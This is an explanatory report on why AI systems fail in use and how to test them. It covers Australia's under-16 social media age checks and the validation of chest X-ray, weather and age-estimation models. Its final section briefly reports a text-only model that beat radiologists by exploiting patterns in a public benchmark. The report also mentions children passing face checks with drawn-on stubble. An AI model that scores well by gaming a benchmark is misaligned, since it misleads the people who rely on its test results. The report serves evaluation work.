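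The last check also weakens if children can repeat it. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator's March compliance update, reports that some platforms let under-16s retry the same method until it classed them as 16 or over. A check that stops 95% of children on each attempt would stop only about 60% of those who try ten times, if the attempts were independent. Repeated estimates of the same face are not independent, so the real drop would probably be smaller.

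### Fifty accounts declared as age 16

After the law took effect, KJR, the software-testing firm that carried out testing for the 2025 trial, opened 50 accounts on the live platforms and gave the user's age as 16 on each. Kaye reported in July 2026 that no platform had asked for proof of age on any of them, either at sign-up or later, and that all 50 were still active.

The result of "none out of 50" covers only nine of the ten platforms, because the testers did not open an account on the tenth. That platform is evidently Kick, which refused to create an account without proof of age. Kick said it could not rely on inference because it was too new to have enough data on its users. Any new account has the same problem, even on an old platform, because there is little behaviour to analyse yet.

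The test showed directly that testers could open accounts on nine platforms by claiming to be 16. A 13-year-old who made the same claim would presumably have gotten in too.

The test provides much weaker evidence about inference. No child was using these accounts, so the software had no underage user to find. If it had classified the user as an adult based on the account's activity, it would have been right not to ask for proof. A Meta spokesperson made a similar objection, saying it was unclear whether the testers had posted or behaved as a real child under 16 would. The spokesperson also said the test seemed inconsistent with the regulator's guidance, under which platforms request formal verification when behaviour suggests a user is too young or when someone reports an account.

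Some of the accounts received advertisements for youth banking products, which KJR director Andrew Hammond took as a sign that the platforms had registered the users' age range. But the platforms may have used the stated age of 16, so the advertisements do not show that the software could recognise a 14-year-old who claimed to be 16.

The sample is also small for any one platform, with five or six accounts on each if they were spread evenly. A platform that asked 40% of such users for proof of age would have about a 6% chance of asking none of them. A better test of age inference would follow real children of known age, with their parents' consent, and count how many the software flagged within a set period.

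In Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line*, the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents the age-check industry, argues that age assurance has not failed but "has barely been tried". It wants the law to set minimum levels of accuracy. KJR's results support the first point, since the testers never encountered a face or document check on the nine platforms. But the trial suggests that giving everyone a face check with a threshold of 16 would still let in most 15-year-olds. A minimum accuracy requirement would help only if it covered people close to the age limit and counted the children the platform never checked.

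### What happened to real children's accounts

Surveys of families are better evidence of what happens to underage users. In the regulator's survey of parents, nearly a third said their under-16 child still had at least one account after the law took effect. According to iTnews' *Australia readies social media court action*, two-thirds of those parents said the platform had not asked the child's age. eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) also gives this as the most common reason children kept their accounts.

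The figures show that many children never faced an age check, but they do not measure how accurate the checks were, because the group that kept accounts excludes children who failed a check and lost their only account. Parents also may not know about every account or check.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 shortly before the restrictions began and again three months later. BMJ Group reports that over 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, mostly with their own accounts. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most commonly being asked to state their age (24–39%). Only 13–27% had uploaded a selfie. The ranges probably reflect differences between platforms.

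The regulator's compliance update identified several causes besides repeated attempts. Some platforms did not use inference. Some asked for a photo only when a user tried to change their stated age, not when they signed up. Others encouraged children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, which could wrongly pass them.

### Removed accounts and remaining users

The Star's *'A minute to get around it'* (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and had prevented access for another 310,000 by early March 2026. One child may have had several of these accounts. The Age Verification Providers Association says the 4.7 million belonged to "honest kids" who had registered as under 16. If that is largely right, the platforms could have found most of these accounts by searching for birth dates, and the total is weak evidence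 of their ability to detect children who lied.

In August 2026, Meta announced that it had deactivated 750,000 accounts it believed belonged to Australian under-16s. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant told a Senate committee that relying on companies' own numbers was like "relying on the accused to write their own confession", according to Biometric Update's *Australia's eSafety boss seeks easier access to documents in ongoing battle*. Even if Meta's count is correct, it doesn't show what share of underage accounts the company found, because nobody knows how many there were.

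The regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. *Early days, early insights* (2026), which gives the first results, compares their answers from November and December 2025 with those from March and April 2026. The share of under-16s with accounts fell modestly, by a little over 10% according to Biometric Update. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones. MLex's *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (2026) attributes this largely to a lack of effective age checks. Outlook India, citing Reuters, reports that over 80% of under-16s were still using social media. That figure can be higher than the share with accounts because some children use a parent's login or watch videos without signing in.

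These results cover only the first months. Amanda Third, an academic who advised the trial and is working on the regulator's study, told Kaye that platforms were always expected to start with users who had stated an age under 16 and move on to age inference by mid-2026. She thought later data might show a larger effect.

There is less evidence about people platforms wrongly blocked. Sims reports that some 16-year-olds lost their accounts by mistake, while some parents said face checks had estimated children as young as 11 to be 18 or even over 30. The totals for removed accounts include no separate count of users who were old enough. The trial's 14% rate for 16-year-olds is no substitute for that count, because it applies only to those who take a face check, some of whom can then prove their age with a document.

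### Higher fines and a planned court case

In March 2026, the regulator announced investigations into five platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Meta replied that the government's trial had found "natural error margins" around the age of 16. That fairly describes the face-check results and is a reason not to expect perfect enforcement. But error margins don't explain why platforms never asked many children for proof of age, or why some let children keep trying until they passed.

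In May, Inman Grant told senators that her office had not yet decided whether the platforms were taking reasonable steps, which she called a "high standard" to prove (AAP, *Jury out on child ban compliance by social media giants*). In June, the government announced that it would double the maximum fine and let the regulator compel companies to hand over evidence of what they had done (Reuters, *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms*, 2026).

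Reports differ on the new maximum fine. IBTimes UK's *'Doing the Bare Minimum'* gives it as A$99 million, double the original A$49.5 million. The old maximum had risen to A$54.6 million by the end of July, and doubling that gives the A$109.2 million reported in October.

On 19 October 2026, Communications Minister Anika Wells said she expected court action against all five platforms. Inman Grant was using her new powers to prepare the case, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*, which carried Bloomberg's interview with Wells.

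## Which tests would have revealed the failures earlier

Suitable tests could have revealed most of the weaknesses in the nine cases before anyone relied on the systems.

| Case | Failure or limit | Distribution shift | Test that shows it | Possible before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research X-ray classifiers | Used the hospital or the image source as a clue to disease | The clue loses its link with disease elsewhere | X-rays from other hospitals; swapping markers between images | Yes |
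| Seven lung cancer products | Sensitivity from 21% to 78% | None between products, which all read the same X-rays | All products on the same consecutive patients | Yes |
| AI sorting in the NHS | Faster reports, no faster diagnosis | None needed to explain it | Randomised trial of the whole pathway | Partly: it needs live use, but at a few hospitals |
| Vision-language models | Missed most nodules; some hardly used the image | Not established | X-rays with and without the finding; another patient's X-ray | Yes |
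| AI weather models on records | Older models underestimated extremes | Weather beyond the local training range, though smoothing also contributes | Separate scores for records in held-back years | Yes |
| AI hurricane forecasts | Weaker on intensity than on track | None needed; coarse data blur the strongest winds | Separate scores for track and intensity | Partly: on past storms, then in live seasons |
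| Facial age estimation | Errors vary by age, group and type of photo | Different people and cameras | Results for each group at the threshold in use | Yes |
| Altered faces | Drawn stubble got children accepted | Users change their appearance to pass | The same face with and without the alteration | Yes |
| Australia's under-16 rule | Many children never faced an effective check | Users lie about their age, but the procedure is the main problem | Children of known age going through the whole process | Partly: sign-up yes, but inference needs account history |

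A "yes" means that someone could have run the test before launch, not that a company neglected to run it. Several of the systems were research models that nobody had deployed.

### External validation at several sites

Testing a network at another hospital reveals whether it depends on the habits of the hospital where it trained, but results from a single outside site can be misleading. *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on nine groups of patients. Six of the models analysed CT scans rather than chest X-rays, some together with other patient data, and two were simple statistical formulas based on facts such as age and nodule size.

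None of the models was best everywhere. Sybil, an AI model that estimates cancer risk from one CT scan, shows how much the choice of test site matters.

| Patients | Number (with cancer) | Sybil's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back participants in the US screening trial that supplied its training data | 898 (149) | 0.88 |
| Screening programme at Vanderbilt University | 882 (24) | 0.78 |
| Nodules found by chance, Pittsburgh | 117 (48) | 0.89 |
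| Nodules found by chance, 12 centres in the DECAMP research programme | 131 (64) | 0.61 |
| Nodules suspicious enough for a biopsy, Vanderbilt | 373 (230) | 0.62 |

A developer who had tested Sybil only in Pittsburgh would have concluded that it worked as well there as on its home data, but testing it only on the DECAMP patients would have suggested that it hardly worked at all. Some of the difference comes from how researchers selected the patients. For the DECAMP group, they matched cancers with harmless nodules of similar size, which removed one of the most useful clues. The biopsy group contained cases that doctors had already found hard to judge, and the four models tested on it had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.62.

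In RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, lead researcher Thomas Li concludes that developers need to test at several institutions and in several clinical settings. Even those tests will not expose a shortcut that works everywhere, such as relying on chest drains or facial hair.

### Subgroups and deliberately hard cases

Breaking results down by subgroup can reveal a shortcut without any new images. Subgroup results showed that a pneumothorax detector did worse on patients without a chest drain, and that an age estimator with a low average error accepted many East African girls. But someone first has to think of the subgroup and label which images belong to it, and a gap between groups doesn't show what caused it.

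A hospital can also collect cases it expects to be difficult. *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, describes doing this at Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals near Toronto. The hospitals were considering an outside developer's classifier that would sort X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists could read the abnormal ones first. The researchers tested it on 410 images: the 250 most recent routine X-rays and 160 they picked for their difficulty. They also tested three classifiers trained on public collections.

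| Images | Number | Sensitivity of the developer's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | not stated | 95.9% |
| Routine X-rays | 250 | 75.2% |
| Poor image quality | 40 (20 abnormal) | 80.0% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% |
| A single finding | 20 | 50.0% |
| Pneumothorax with a chest drain | 20 | 60.0% |
| Pneumothorax without a chest drain | 20 | 60.0% |

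On the routine X-rays, sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure, and specificity was 82.9% instead of 93.4%. The three other classifiers found 53% to 71% of the abnormal routine X-rays, and 15% to 50% of those with critical, unusual or single findings.

A distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. The developer's software looked for ten kinds of abnormality in and around the lungs, while the hospital labelled each X-ray as normal or abnormal. The search for unusual cases included terms such as "bullet" and "mastectomy", which describe findings the software may not have been designed to detect. Missing them was still a failure for the hospital, because it would have moved those patients down the queue.

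A radiologist then reviewed the errors and found that all four classifiers had missed an obvious pneumomediastinum (air trapped in the middle of the chest), which can be a surgical emergency. A hospital might decide against buying a classifier because of one such miss, even though it would barely affect an average over thousands of X-rays.

With only 20 images in each group, the test could have missed a large difference in sensitivity between X-rays with and without a drain. The results were identical, but the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Most of the difficult categories also contained only abnormal images, so a classifier that called every X-ray abnormal would have scored 100% on them. Weather researchers call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. A set of difficult cases should also include normal X-rays that are easily mistaken for abnormal ones.

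The hospital also has to decide in advance what counts as success. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) describes a test of breast-screening software at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The software rated 92% of mammograms with a detected cancer as intermediate or high risk, in line with the vendor's benchmark of over 90%. The figure was about 80% when the software also had to mark the cancer's location correctly.

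### Controlled changes to the input

None of these tests proves why a system made a mistake. To find out, researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same, as they did when they swapped the markers on X-rays, drew stubble on children's faces or gave a language model another patient's X-ray. This takes little work for image systems, and researchers don't have to wait for rare cases.

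The tester has to suspect the right feature, however, and a clumsy edit can confuse a model for unrelated reasons. The result also doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. For example, testing whether a drawn-on moustache fools an age check doesn't measure how many children will draw one. In weather forecasting, the equivalent experiment is expensive because researchers have to retrain the model, so they used a small, older model when they removed strong storms from the training data.

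### Silent running on live data

In a silent trial, software processes new cases at the site where it will be used, but staff don't see the results. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, such a trial can measure the software's accuracy on these cases and expose technical faults, delays and incompatible data. The trial cannot establish whether the software saves time or changes decisions.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run of Annalise's software at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester in June and July 2024. The software can report 124 findings, and each hospital must choose which ones move an X-ray up the queue. The researchers compared three lists of these priority findings on 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs and on the X-rays of 1,282 patients with lung cancer.

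| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers prioritised | Share of all GP-requested X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (the final choice) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A hospital that switched the software on without this test might have put more than a third of its X-rays at the front of the queue. The sensitivity figures are probably too high, though. Two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so the researchers used earlier patients whose radiologist had already reported an abnormality. The test therefore leaves out cancers that radiologists overlook. The researchers also used the same images to help choose the final list and to score it. The team included staff from Annalise and the company that supplied the software platform.

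Silent running would work less well for age checks. A platform could run age inference on its existing accounts before a law takes effect, but it wouldn't know the users' true ages. Users would also have no reason to deceive a check that has no consequences, so the trial would miss later attempts to pass with a false beard or someone else's face.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites another review that found no formal guidance on silent trials. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing such guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

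### End-to-end trials

Only live use can show whether a system improves the result people care about. Stavropoulou and colleagues note that earlier tests had found high sensitivity and specificity for the software in the LungIMPACT trial. Those results did not show whether patients would be diagnosed sooner.

Before the trial, hospitals could have calculated from their own records that even instant reports would cut only about 4% from the typical wait for a diagnosis, unless they also led to earlier CT scans. Hospitals would still have needed the trial to learn whether earlier reports led to earlier scans.

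Trials can also detect how people react, which no test on stored images can measure. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes a "cry wolf" effect, in which readers who see too many false alarms stop trusting the software.

Randomised trials are expensive and slow. LungIMPACT took three years from registration to publication, and companies release new versions of their software in the meantime. A trial also tests only one way of using the software. UCLH (2026) reports that the LungIMPACT researchers now want hospitals to redesign the pathway so that a suspicious X-ray automatically leads to a CT booking and a specialist referral before the patient leaves. Another trial would be needed to test whether that helps. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a cheaper step before randomised ones.

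### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring can detect changes that no earlier test could have included, such as a new scanner or a new trick teenagers use to get past age checks. Weather services find out within days whether their forecasts were right.

A hospital soon learns which flagged patients had cancer, because they go on to have a CT, but it learns about missed cancers much later. In LungIMPACT, the software and the reader both classed the X-rays of 33 patients with cancer as normal, and the median time to diagnosis for these patients was 177 days. Meanwhile, the hospital can track the share of X-rays that the software flags. A sudden rise from 20% to 30% would be a reason to investigate, although a flu outbreak could cause it as easily as a fault.

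A platform that checks ages can count repeated attempts and look for accounts whose behaviour doesn't match their recorded age, but a child who passes the check and behaves like an older user will go undetected. Occasional tests with volunteers of known age would reveal some of the failures that this monitoring misses.

### How many cases a test needs

All of these tests can fail for lack of cases. If software finds a share *p* of *n* cancers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

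margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The Sheffield comparison of seven products included 72 visible cancers. For a product that found about half of them, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 72), or about 12 percentage points, so a measured sensitivity of 50% is compatible with a true sensitivity between 38% and 62%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would require about 384 cancers, or some 28,000 patients at the Sheffield rate of 72 cancers in 5,235 patients.

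Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity because nearly everyone is healthy. With 5,163 people who had no visible cancer, the margin of error for specificity was less than 1.5 percentage points. Sensitivity is much harder to measure within subgroups. If one group accounts for seven of the 72 cancers, the margin of error for that group is about 37 points, which makes the result almost useless.

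Sheffield collected its X-rays over eight months, so at the same pace it would need about three and a half years to reach 28,000 patients. Seven similar hospitals could reach that number in six months and would also test the AI at several sites. Alternatively, a study could measure sensitivity on a large collection of known cancers and specificity on ordinary patients, as the Greater Manchester researchers did.

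A hospital needs fewer cases if it only wants to know whether a product is clearly worse than advertised. Sanayei and colleagues considered a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% and calculated how many abnormal images a test would need to have an 80% chance of confirming that the sensitivity is above a chosen minimum. The test would need 19 images for a minimum of 70%, 68 for 85% and 203 for 90%. The researchers estimated that their hospitals, which take about 40,000 chest X-rays a year, could collect over 80% of the 410 test images within six months.

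Some events, such as strong hurricanes, are too rare to provide enough test cases. Forecasters can test a model on past storms it wasn't trained on, but each strong storm they hold back leaves one fewer for training. Simulated storms provide more test cases, but the value of a good score on them depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Requirements and standards in 2026

The EU's medical device regulation requires a clinical evaluation before a product gets its CE mark and surveillance after it goes on sale but, as Miró Catalina and colleagues pointed out, it does not specifically require external validation. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices and tightened its own surveillance rules in June 2025. NHS organisations must also assess the clinical risks of the software they install, under the DCB0160 standard. The Greater Manchester team used its silent run to prepare this assessment.

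The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices by comparing them with one already on the market. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an FDA proposal that covers a product's whole life. In it, the FDA asks companies to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor for drift, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*), and FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final.

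Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, a company can describe planned changes in advance and, if the agency accepts the plan, make them without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This makes weaknesses easier to fix, but a hospital's own test results may then apply to a version it no longer uses. Hospitals would be wise to keep their test images and repeat the test after each update.

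**Weather forecasts.** Weather centres test more consistently than the other two fields, mostly without legal pressure. The World Meteorological Organization specifies common scores so that centres can compare their global forecasts, and the US National Hurricane Center publishes its errors every year. Many of these scores are averages, which hid the older AI models' difficulty predicting record-breaking weather. A service that switches to an AI model needs separate scores for extremes.

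ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international framework for age assurance, covers matters such as performance, privacy and security but sets no universal minimum accuracy. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a biometric system detects attacks such as printed photographs, screens and masks. Testers report the share of each kind of attack that the system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users it rejects. The standard has no pass mark, and a good result applies only to the kinds of attack tested, so success against masks doesn't show that a system can handle a real child with drawn-on stubble. A platform could also use software that does well under both standards and still never ask most children to take the check.

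### Tests that become training targets

Once a test influences sales, developers have a reason to optimise for it. A text-only model beat radiologists on questions about X-rays by learning patterns in a public collection of questions. NIST reduces this risk by keeping its test photographs secret and limiting submissions, but developers can still use each published score to see which version of their software did better.

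Even without any tuning, the winning product's score exaggerates its quality. Suppose seven products each have a true sensitivity of 50% and make independent errors. In a test on 72 cancers, the top scorer would detect about 58% on average, by luck. A buyer should therefore test the winner again on new patients before trusting its score.

AuntMinnie reports that Schaefer-Prokop and Schalekamp, in their editorial on the Sheffield comparison, call for a common framework for comparing AI products. Whoever runs it could publish the methods and scoring rules while keeping the images secret and replacing them regularly. Hospitals can do the same with their own test sets, as long as they never give the images to the vendor for training.
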